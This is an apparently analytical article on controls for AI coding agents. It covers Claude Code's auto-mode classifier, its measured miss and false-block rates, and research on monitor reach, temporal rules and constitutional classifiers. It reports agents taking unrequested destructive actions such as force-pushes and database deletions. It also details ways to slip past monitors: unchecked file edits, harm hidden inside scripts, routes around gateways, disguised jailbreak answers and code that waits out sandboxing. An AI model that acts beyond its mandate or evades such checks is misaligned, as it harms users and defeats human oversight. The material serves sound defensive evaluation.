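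Writing only one token in the first stage saves a lot of time, as shorter answers did in the laboratory. The second stage also reuses most of the first stage's work. A language model must process its whole input before it writes anything, and the record of a long session can be very large. The two stages' inputs are identical up to the final instruction, so the server can store the results of processing the shared part and load them for the second stage. Both stages must use the same model for this to work, because a different model would have to process the record again.

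The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, mentions only a possible "small impact" on tokens, cost and delay. If the first stage took half a second and the second took four, the average harmless action would wait 0.5 + 0.085 × 4 = 0.84 seconds, and 200 of them would add just under three minutes to a session. Reasoning about every action would add more than 13 minutes.

But auto mode saves time compared with human approval. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

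### What the classifier does not receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own text because it could mislead the classifier, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also removes tool results, which may contain instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page. A separate probe scans these results before the agent reads them, but it only adds a warning to suspicious ones.

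Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. Including the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at recognising overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The classifier loses useful information as well. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. It also can't examine a script that was already in the project, since it receives only the command that runs the script. (If the agent wrote the script during the session, the text is in an earlier tool call, and the classifier's instructions tell it to evaluate that text.)

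Claude Code itself, not the agent, now supplies some of the missing facts, so the agent can't distort them. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and passes the answer to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it also checks whether the destination of an upload is public, private or trusted.

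An agent may also delegate part of its task to a second agent. The first agent's instructions then take the place of the user's messages, so any action they request would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, each action the second agent takes, and its full history when it finishes. The final check only adds a warning to the results.

The classifier can also lose information it needs during a long session. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks uploads to the shared repository, but it must find that message in the conversation record each time. Anthropic warns that the restriction can disappear when Claude Code condenses the conversation, and recommends a fixed rule for any restriction that must hold.

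### Fewer false blocks, more misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on tool calls by its own employees, on overeager actions from real sessions, and on synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
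| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it clears some of the dangerous actions the first stage flagged. If one checked action in 1,000 were dangerous, for every 10,000 actions the second stage would prevent about 800 false blocks and let one more dangerous action through. That may be worthwhile for someone editing a website, but not if the extra action wipes a customer database.

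Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 17% miss rate corresponds to nine cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so it is presumably an average over several runs.

The true miss rate may also be higher than 17% because of how Anthropic chose and used the cases. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same cases to tune the first stage and decide what information to give the classifier.

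In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the agent might then force-push, overwriting the existing history without the user having asked for that. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

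False blocks still occur in long sessions. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one in 200 checked actions is 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%. A session of that length averages 0.8 false blocks, compared with 17 if the first stage were used alone. Each one usually leads to a single retry, since the agent looks for another route. False blocks alone would take about 5,000 checked actions to reach the limit of 20.

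Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May included a refusal. At Anthropic's false-block rate, a session with 26 checked actions would have a 10% chance of at least one false block, if false blocks were independent. So Gusto's sessions must have few checked actions, or its false blocks must be rarer than Anthropic's or concentrated in a few sessions. Vorwerck presents the 10% as evidence that the classifier does useful work, but the figure doesn't show how many of the refusals were correct.

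### The case for making auto mode the default

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. By then, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, so they did scrutinise some of what they were asked to approve.

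The main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through the session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. (Approving it did nothing dangerous.) The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures also allow a breakdown by who stopped what:

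| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed every command the classifier allowed, as attentively as they did in the experiment, they would have stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. They might have done better with fewer prompts, since they refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

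That decline is good evidence of approval fatigue, but the overall figure of 13.6% may be too low for developers at work. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a mistake and knew less about what was normal for the project. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not that the test concerned approvals, and this may have made them more careful.

Anthropic reports the classifier's 89% without saying how many different commands the researchers planted or how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. The second figure matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The comparison is also with people who approve out of habit, and in March Anthropic conceded that for someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

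However, a quarter of sessions had no approval prompts, so many users were not reviewing anything. If dangerous commands were spread evenly over all sessions, and users who saw prompts did as well as the testers, human approval would stop only about 10% of those commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an unrequested action at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates for ordinary use are probably much lower.

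The users in this comparison chose their own mode, which could explain some of the gap. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Anthropic recommends personal review for such high-stakes changes. If many users do the same, manual sessions contain more of the work that could do serious harm, and would look worse even if both kinds of approval were equally good.

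Two outside organisations tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs used prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, but the models resisted almost every attack by themselves. With permission checks off, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so the classifier had very little to stop.

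Anthropic ran or commissioned all of this research, and it has a commercial interest in the result because agents that wait less for approval do more work and use more of the models it sells. The company reports that business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, although keen users may have been the first to adopt it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. Later in August, Willison (2026) relayed a security researcher's claim to have found an attack that usually worked against auto mode.

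When Anthropic changed the default, it stopped charging for the classifier's tokens on individual and team plans, which removed one reason to switch it off. By November, auto mode was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. According to Anthropic, separate classifier calls still counted towards token usage that month for enterprise customers and developers who pay by use, except in sessions where the server reviewed actions as part of its normal requests to the model.

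### File edits that skip the classifier

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of auto mode, run in April. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests in which the user's goal is clear but the exact target, scope or risk may not be. The agent has to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. For example, a user asks it to cancel a stale job for ticket 4812, and the list contains similar jobs that belong to other people. Fixed rules define which targets each request covers. A language model judged each action against those rules, and a person who rechecked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

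The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 93 of them (36.8%) were file edits that the classifier never received.

| Route | Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits, no check | 93 | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| Sent to the classifier | 160 | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| All | 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

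The classifier received 64% of the unsafe actions and recognised 30% of those, so auto mode caught about 19% of all unsafe actions. Sending every edit to the classifier would have raised that share to about 30% if its recall had stayed the same. Raising recall to the 83% in Anthropic's own test, without checking more actions, would have raised it to 53%. The unchecked edits were a serious gap, but on these tasks the classifier's mistakes let more unsafe actions through.

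When the agent couldn't find the usual program for cancelling jobs or removing stored files, it edited the file that recorded them, but not to evade the classifier. In the benchmark, that file is the system's actual state, so deleting an entry has the same effect as running the proper command. In many real systems it wouldn't, because cancelling a job requires a command or a network request, which the classifier would check. The 36.8% figure therefore depends heavily on how the researchers built the test.

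Some teams keep their server settings in project files, and an automatic process may apply an edit within minutes. Version control then helps repair the harm but doesn't prevent it. By November, according to Anthropic, ordinary edits inside the project still skipped the classifier, but the classifier checked some dangerous ones later, when the agent tried to commit or upload them, such as a change to an automated workflow that would send a password to a new destination. Checking at that point avoids a delay at every edit and can still prevent harm, provided the edit has no effect until then.

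The 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues stress. Anthropic's cases were accidents from ordinary work, while AmPermBench was designed with permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier also doesn't receive the tool results that would show who owns a job, and ownership often decides these cases.

False blocks were also far more common than in Anthropic's test, at 31.9%. At that rate, Claude Code would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 63 harmless checked actions and go back to asking the user for approval. The classifier was stricter in production settings, where misses fell from 88% to 75% but false blocks rose from 9% to 35%.

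With no permission checks, the agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely. With auto mode it completed 42, and the whole gain came from restarting services. Since the researchers ran each task only once, a difference of four could be due to chance.

### Harm in the code that a command runs

Even when a command reaches the classifier, its wording may not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which normally removes temporary files. What it deletes depends on instructions stored in the project, so the same command clears old build files in one project and destroys the source code in another.

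The researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked the agent to run also deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the classifier blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins. The test combined auto mode's rules with an agent model and a classifier model from two other companies, so the figures don't describe the product Anthropic ships. But a stronger model would also struggle to tell a dangerous task from its twin if it received the same input for both.

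A stricter check doesn't solve this. When the researchers' own approver was given only the conversation and the command, it reduced harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

Their solution, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access. It records which files the command changed and which connections it attempted, and a language model checks whether those effects fit the user's request. Caper then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with Caper, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and Caper blocked 2.0% of the twins. On 682 more varied development tasks, harm fell less, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

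The record of effects did not slow the approver, whose median decision took 3.2 seconds with it and 3.3 without. Running the command in isolation added about 0.5 seconds if Caper allowed the command and 1.5 seconds if Caper had to undo it. Isolation works only for effects that stay inside the copy. An operator who lets a command contact a live service during the trial run can't take the message back, and malicious code could detect the isolation and wait to act until it is outside.

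## Actions that never reach the check: measuring the reach of runtime controls

Anthropic chose to let ordinary file edits skip auto mode's classifier, but many gaps in a monitor's reach are unintended. They arise when an agent can change a file or contact a server by a route that bypasses the monitor. Making the monitor faster or more accurate would not stop actions taken by such a route.

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents a rule engine that "intercepts every agent's action before execution" and takes less than 0.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Whether it receives every action depends on how the operator connects it to the agent. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit works inside the application and does not isolate the agent at the operating-system level. The 0.1 milliseconds covers only the time to evaluate the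 rules. When several agents communicate over a network, each interaction takes an extra 5–50 milliseconds.

### Fifteen paths and eight placements

*guardscope*, a measurement framework from November 2026, lists 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect. Some are calls to a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to the agent. In others, the agent program itself writes a file, starts a command or opens a network connection. The rest include work passed to another agent, jobs that keep running after the tool call ends, and requests that a tool server sends back to the agent. The researchers compiled the list from existing agent programs with help from two AI models, and it may be incomplete.

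The framework also defines eight placements for a control, starting with no control. Three use a gateway, which relays traffic between the agent and its tool servers, and differ in how much traffic the operator routes through it or blocks. Another three put the check inside the agent program, at the point where it sends tool calls, and one of these adds a gateway. The last puts the control in the kernel. Gateways were the largest group among the products the researchers classified.

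### Predicting reach, then measuring it

The first stage of the method uses the control's source code to determine, for each path, what the control would have to intercept and whether the code intercepts it. It also records the file that supports each conclusion.

The second stage runs 15 fixed actions through a real agent program. A script replays them without a language model, so every run is identical. Before counting starts, the control must block an action that its rules forbid. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would look like one with poor reach.

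A separate sensor records what happens in the kernel, and the researchers compare its record with the control's log. An action counts as checked if the log contains a decision about it, and as bypassed if it took effect without one. It counts as prevented if something other than the rules stopped it, such as a block on network access. When the control logs a refusal, the kernel record must show that the action never happened.

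The researchers mainly used Microsoft's toolkit for the gateway. For the kernel, they used the control that *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes. It attaches small checking programs, called hooks, to kernel operations such as starting a program or opening a file.

| Placement | Paths checked on paper (of 15) | Result for the 15 test actions |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | None checked |
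| Gateway | 1 | Only tool calls over HTTP checked |
| Gateway, direct network access blocked | 1 | Same tool calls checked, 2 network actions prevented |
| Gateway for all tool servers, direct network access blocked | 3 | All 7 tool calls checked, 2 network actions prevented |
| Inside the agent program | 5 | All 7 tool calls checked, other 8 actions bypassed |
| Kernel (ActPlane) | 13 | 7 of the other 8 actions checked, all 7 tool calls bypassed |

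(The middle column leaves out paths where the answer depends on the installation.)

The checks inside the agent program reached seven of the 15 actions, and the kernel control reached a different seven. Together they would have reached 14, missing only one kind of network message that ActPlane's hooks don't cover.

In theory, a control in the kernel can check tool calls to servers, yet ActPlane missed all seven. The researchers explain that placement sets the most a control can check, and that a product may have hooks for only part of that. An operator therefore can't infer a product's reach from its placement. They also conclude that combining placements outside the kernel adds context but no reach. This is true of the five paths that all those placements miss. But according to their table, a gateway may check two paths that checks inside the agent program miss, and blocking direct network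 access stopped two actions that those checks let through.

The reach of seven in 15, or 47%, applies only to this set of actions, which uses four of the 15 paths. It would be higher for an agent that works almost entirely through tool calls and lower for one that mostly runs scripts. An action counts as checked whether or not the control made the right decision about it.

### More actions, less context

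Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the file r.txt, and the agent calls its file-reading tool. A check inside the agent program receives the tool's name, the file's path and the conversation so far, so it can test whether the read fits the request. A control in the kernel receives a record of which process opened r.txt and which parent process started that process. The record would be the same if an attacker's instruction had prompted the read. The kernel control also receives records from programs that have nothing to do with the agent.

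If the agent instead runs a script that opens r.txt, the check inside the agent program may receive only the command that starts the script. The kernel control still receives a record of the file being opened.

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, separates actions that an organisation always forbids from those whose acceptability depends on context. Deleting database records, for example, looks dangerous but may be what the user requested. A kernel record often contains enough information to enforce a fixed ban, but not to determine whether the user wanted a deletion. AgentBouncer addresses this by giving its arbiter the user's task along with the system call.

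Another way is to put the context into the rules beforehand. Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real projects, such as a requirement to run the tests before committing a change. A language model that had read each project translated the rules for several controls, and the researchers replayed 114 violations. Three of the controls examined tool calls, using a language-model judge, text patterns or a record of where data had come from. They detected 34–40% of the violations, while ActPlane detected 77%.

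The controls performed about equally well when the agent broke a rule directly through a tool call. But the three tool-call controls, including the judge, detected almost no violations that happened inside a program that looked harmless from outside.

ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 of 76 harmless runs, compared with 24 to 28 for the tool-call controls. With 32 rules loaded, it added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session and 6.5% to the much heavier job of compiling the Linux kernel. No rule fired in these timing tests, so they exclude the time an agent spends recovering from a block. The agent went on to comply after 98% of detections when ActPlane gave it the reason, but after 31% when ActPlane returned only a generic refusal.

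Developers give agents many instructions that kernel hooks cannot enforce. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 instructions from 64 projects and found that hooks could enforce 45% of them. Another 38% concerned file contents, and 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or style.

### Rules about sequences of actions

Written rules are the most lightweight monitors, but a rule about single actions can miss harm that takes two steps. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with permission to read a database and post chat messages. The agent could read the customer list and then post it to a public channel, and Microsoft's toolkit would allow both steps.

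A temporal rule connects the steps. Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, studies rules under which a forbidden step must not follow a trigger within k steps. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, such a rule is

G(trigger → ¬F[1,k] forbidden step).

G means "at every point in the run", F[1,k] means "at some point in the next k steps", and ¬ means "not". (Zhang's printed formula omits the ¬, so it would require the forbidden step, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

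Software can compile the rule into a small state machine. The machine stays idle until the trigger occurs, then sets a counter to k and subtracts one at each tool call. If the forbidden step comes before the counter runs out, the machine raises an alarm. If the counter runs out first, the machine returns to idle. A new trigger resets the counter. With k = 5, the machine needs seven states: idle, alarm and five counter values. If reading the customer list is the trigger, a public post three steps later raises an alarm, but a post six steps later does not.

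Each check is little more than a table lookup and never misses a violation of the rule as written, but someone has to write the right rule. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, agents obeyed their temporal rules in 100% of cases when a solver checked every step, compared with 82% under AgentSpec. These figures measure obedience to the rules, so they exclude attacks that no rule describes.

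### Can a few rules catch varied attacks?

Zhang argues that the variety of attacks limits what any fixed set of rules can catch. Sort attacks into patterns, each a trigger followed by a forbidden step, and let p1, p2 and so on be their shares from the most common down. With n rules,

recall ≤ p1 + p2 + … + pn.

Eight rules could catch at most 80% of attacks spread evenly over ten patterns, and at most 8% of attacks spread evenly over 100. Zhang measures the variety of attacks with Shannon entropy, which is zero if all attacks follow one pattern and log2(m) bits if they are spread evenly over m patterns.

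To test this, Zhang derived eight rules from 847 attack runs against GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks with planted instructions. Zhang switched off two of the rules because they flagged more than 5% of harmless runs. The monitor caught 69% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini and 75% on DeepSeek's chat model, but only 13% and 6% on two Gemini models. Attacks on the Gemini models had by far the highest entropy, and across all eight models, the correlation between entropy and the share of attacks caught was −0.87.

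The bound follows if each attack belongs to one pattern and each rule catches only one pattern. The second assumption is much too strong. A rule that forbids any message outside the company after any read of customer data covers many combinations of tools. Broad rules cause more false alarms, so a practical limit may well exist, but it depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts, and the bound doesn't include false alarms.

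A rule that follows data can cover even more patterns. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that labels files as public or sensitive and copies the label whenever data moves. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but a single rule against uploading sensitive files allows the first and stops the second. The rule still works if the data passes through ten temporary files.

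Tether stopped every attack within its scope in two coding benchmarks, with false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. It would stop a smaller share of all attacks, because its scope excludes those that act through services it can't trace and those where the harm lies only in the meaning of what the agent writes. Tether also adds more overhead than a counter because, like Caper, it first runs every command in an isolated copy.

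High entropy doesn't imply a low ceiling either. Suppose 80% of attacks follow one pattern and the rest are spread evenly over 1,024 others. The entropy is 2.7 bits, close to the 2.81 that Zhang reports for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet one rule catches 80% of attacks. Zhang proposes that operators measure entropy before deployment and expect recall below 20% if it exceeds 2 bits, which would be badly wrong in this case. Low entropy is more informative, because below 1 bit the most common pattern always accounts for more than half of attacks.

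The Gemini figures also contradict each other. Zhang puts the ceiling for eight rules on Gemini 2.5 Flash at 27%. If the eight most common patterns made up only 27% of attacks, no other pattern could exceed 3.4%, and the other patterns alone would contribute at least 3.6 bits of entropy, more than the reported 2.81 bits. In Zhang's breakdown of 135 missed attacks, seven clusters contain 40% of the attacks, so seven rules could exceed the stated ceiling. Seven equal clusters would give 2.81 bits, which suggests that the calculation left out the other 60%.

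Zhang also took the patterns only from attacks the monitor missed, but the bound applies to all attacks. For GPT-4o-mini, one pattern reportedly accounts for 96% of attacks. If that means 96% of the missed attacks, one more rule could raise recall from 69% to nearly 99%.

When Zhang derived new rules from Gemini's own attacks, recall stayed at 6%. Zhang treats this as confirmation of the bound, but the bound is 27%, which left plenty of room for improvement. False alarms may be a better explanation. The largest clusters include a balance check followed by a transfer, which honest customers also do, so a rule against it might exceed the limit on false positives.

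For the six models outside the Gemini family, the stated ceilings are 79–98%, and actual recall was 23 to 54 percentage points lower. The results are better evidence that rules derived from attacks on one model can work poorly on another. An operator who changes the agent's model should retest the rules even if they haven't changed.

### Measuring reach before buying a faster monitor

If harmful actions were distributed like the 15 actions in the guardscope test, a blocking check inside the agent program with 80% recall would catch 7/15 × 0.8, or about 37%, of them. Making the check instant would leave that share unchanged, and increasing its recall to 95% would raise the share to 44%. Adding a kernel control to the original check would raise it to 56%, even if the control had less context and so recognised only 40% of the harmful actions it examined.

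By measuring reach, an operator may also find paths that can be closed instead of monitored. In the test, blocking direct network access stopped two actions without a monitor check. Closing a path the agent never needs doesn't interfere with its work and avoids the delay of a check.

A control can also be installed but inactive. Microsoft's rule engine allows every action when no rules are loaded, and Microsoft warns that the dashboard may still show the agent as governed. *guardscope* mentions three kernel versions on which ActPlane was tried, and ActPlane's kernel programs failed to load on two of them. A speed test of the rule engine would not reveal either problem, but attempting a forbidden action and checking whether the installed control blocks it would.

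## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: cutting the cost of checking every reply

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers read what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back, and block replies that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic developed them for chat, and they cover only this kind of harm. They are relevant to agents because an agent's tool calls also begin as text the model writes. A monitor that reads this text receives every call, however the action is then carried out, but it can't track what a script does once it runs.

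Checking every reply takes a lot of compute because the monitor has to process nearly all the text that the model processes. The first version of the classifiers added about 24% to the compute used for inference (running a model, as opposed to training it). A redesign published a year later cut the added compute to about 1%, partly by reusing numbers that Claude had already computed.

### The first version and its cost

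*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense against universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on most questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training would need reliable answers to nearly all their questions because they couldn't tell which answers were wrong. An attack that works once is therefore much less dangerous than one that works almost every time.

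The constitution is a list of plain-language rules about what content is allowed, such as explanations of school chemistry, and what is forbidden, such as help obtaining restricted chemicals. The researchers use a language model to write example conversations for each rule, then train classifiers on those conversations. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

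The first version had two classifiers. The input classifier examined the user's request. The output classifier read the reply as Claude wrote it, and after each token it estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. If the estimate rose above a threshold, Claude stopped writing.

The output classifier reads a reply while the user is receiving it, so a correct verdict can come too late. In a test with 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 of the blocked replies the user would already have received harmful information. In the coverage formula, recall was 96.7% and timeliness 98.8%, so coverage was about 95.5%. Timing is easier with a tool call because an incomplete call does nothing, so the software can wait for the verdict before running it. The software must still act on the verdict, however. During human testing, a programming error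 let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply, and one tester's attack appeared to be universal until the researchers found the error.

That human testing involved about 183 active participants and an estimated 4,720 hours. Nobody obtained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the system participants attacked was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a more usable version from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and evaluated it with automated attacks. This version refused over 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and inference compute rose by 23.7%.

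The 23.7% is an estimate based on Anthropic's prices per token, not a measurement of computing time or delay. It comes from a sample of 1,000 exchanges in which the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average reply 607. About 97% of what the input and output classifiers read was input, so most of the expense came from having a second model read long inputs that Claude was reading anyway. Agents have a similar imbalance, because the files and tool results they read are often much longer than the commands they write.

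*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overhead and the refusals limited how widely Anthropic could deploy this version. The redesign went through three stages, and the first made the classifiers need more compute.

### Judging the reply together with the request

Further testing had revealed two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker scattered a harmful request through harmless material, so the input classifier did not flag it. In the other, the attacker had Claude disguise its answer, so the output classifier, which never received the request, did not flag the answer.

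Disguises of this kind also make Claude less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. Because the two attacks lowered the score by different amounts, the researchers worried that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

The researchers replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which processes the reply together with the request. It first assesses the request alone, then updates its assessment with each batch of tokens in the reply. As in auto mode, the server reuses its work on the shared input, so the classifier doesn't have to process the request again for each batch.

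The new classifier read both sides of the conversation and used 50% more compute than the old design. It was a Haiku-sized model, whereas a smaller model had read the replies in the old design. In human testing, participants found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design.

### A smaller model as the first stage

To offset the extra compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a second classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first classifier, about a third the size of the second, read all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to the second, the only one that could refuse.

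Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4, mostly because the second-stage classifier was updated and run more efficiently. Those changes alone cut compute to a third of what the old classifier used, and adding the first stage reduced it by a further factor of about 1.8.

The saving was limited because the first stage used most of the compute. In the two-stage formula, if the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first uses about 0.33 and escalated exchanges add 0.1 × 1, for a total of 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share the paper reports. Even if the first stage had escalated nothing, the total would have fallen by less than a quarter, so a much larger saving required a first stage that used much less compute.

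### How an activation probe works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Most of them are normally not needed after that, but an activation probe reads them while they are available.

Anthropic's probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

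z_t = W · ψ_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here ψ_t is the list of activations from all layers at token t, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The first line gives a score, and the second turns it into the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 means about 95%.

Such a simple calculation can work because the guarded model has already analyzed the request. To answer a question about chemistry, Claude must compute something about the request's subject, purpose and wording, whatever language or format the user chose. A small external classifier is a weaker model that has to repeat this analysis.

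Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, to illustrate how much computation a probe needs. For the 27-billion-parameter version, they assume 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, so it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. An external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. By the same rule of thumb of two operations per parameter, the guarded model itself needs 54 billion, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of one percent to the model's computation.

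The probe also saves time. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in an earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that a probe can score a reply while the model is writing it, whereas a separate classifier must run at least once more after receiving the text. But using a probe requires access to the model's activations. A company that rents a model through an ordinary interface receives text, so it depends on the provider to run one.

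### Smoothing the scores and weighting the mistakes

False alarms add up over the tokens of a reply, as they do over the steps of an agent's run. If errors were independent, a probe that wrongly flagged one token in 10,000 would stop about 6% of harmless 600-token replies. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over the last 16 tokens during training. If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, so the single high score does not stop the reply.

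In use, the probe keeps a running average instead. With each new token, it moves the average part of the way towards the latest score, so recent tokens have the most influence. The probe has to store only one number, rather than the 16 required for a 16-token window.

Training is also difficult because each example has a single label for the whole exchange. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would label this paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe's estimate there towards 50%. A monitor that has to decide during the reply would then overestimate the risk of ordinary openings.

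The researchers' solution is to give more weight to mistakes at tokens with high scores. The weight of token t is

w_t = e^(z̄_t) / (sum of e^(z̄) over all scored tokens),

where z̄_t is the smoothed score. If three tokens have smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 2, the third gets almost 99% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, provided that it gives a high score once the harmful part begins. In a harmless exchange, a single confident alarm dominates the loss (the number that training tries to reduce). That suits the task, because one alarm is enough to stop a reply.

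The researchers compared versions of the probe on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges. They set each version's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining them reduced it further. With both techniques and activations from every layer, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the external classifier from the first stage of the previous design and almost as well as the one built from Haiku 4.5.

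These figures come from stored attacks on other systems, so the attackers could not adapt to the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. The researchers cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, and an agent's session can easily be longer. Google's experience, described in the next section, shows how length can make probes less reliable.

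### Combining the probe with an external classifier

Anthropic's final design uses the probe as the first stage and a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 as the second. The probe scores every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the external classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines both scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

This differs from a two-stage check in which the second verdict replaces the first. Suppose the probe gives an escalated exchange a score of 4 and the external classifier gives it −2. The combined score is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, so a confident probe can outweigh a mildly reassuring classifier. With a probe score of 1 and a classifier score of −4, the combined score is −1.25, and the reply would normally continue. (The exact outcome depends on the threshold for refusal.)

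Averaging helps most when two monitors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how the monitors ranked the recorded jailbreaks and found that the two external classifiers' rankings were more alike than those of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier. This fits the earlier warning that monitors from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs. Together, the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and fewer than the two external classifiers did together.

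The researchers chose each pair's best weighting on the same data they used to compare the pairs, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. This probably matters little for the probe paired with the Haiku 4.5 classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well.

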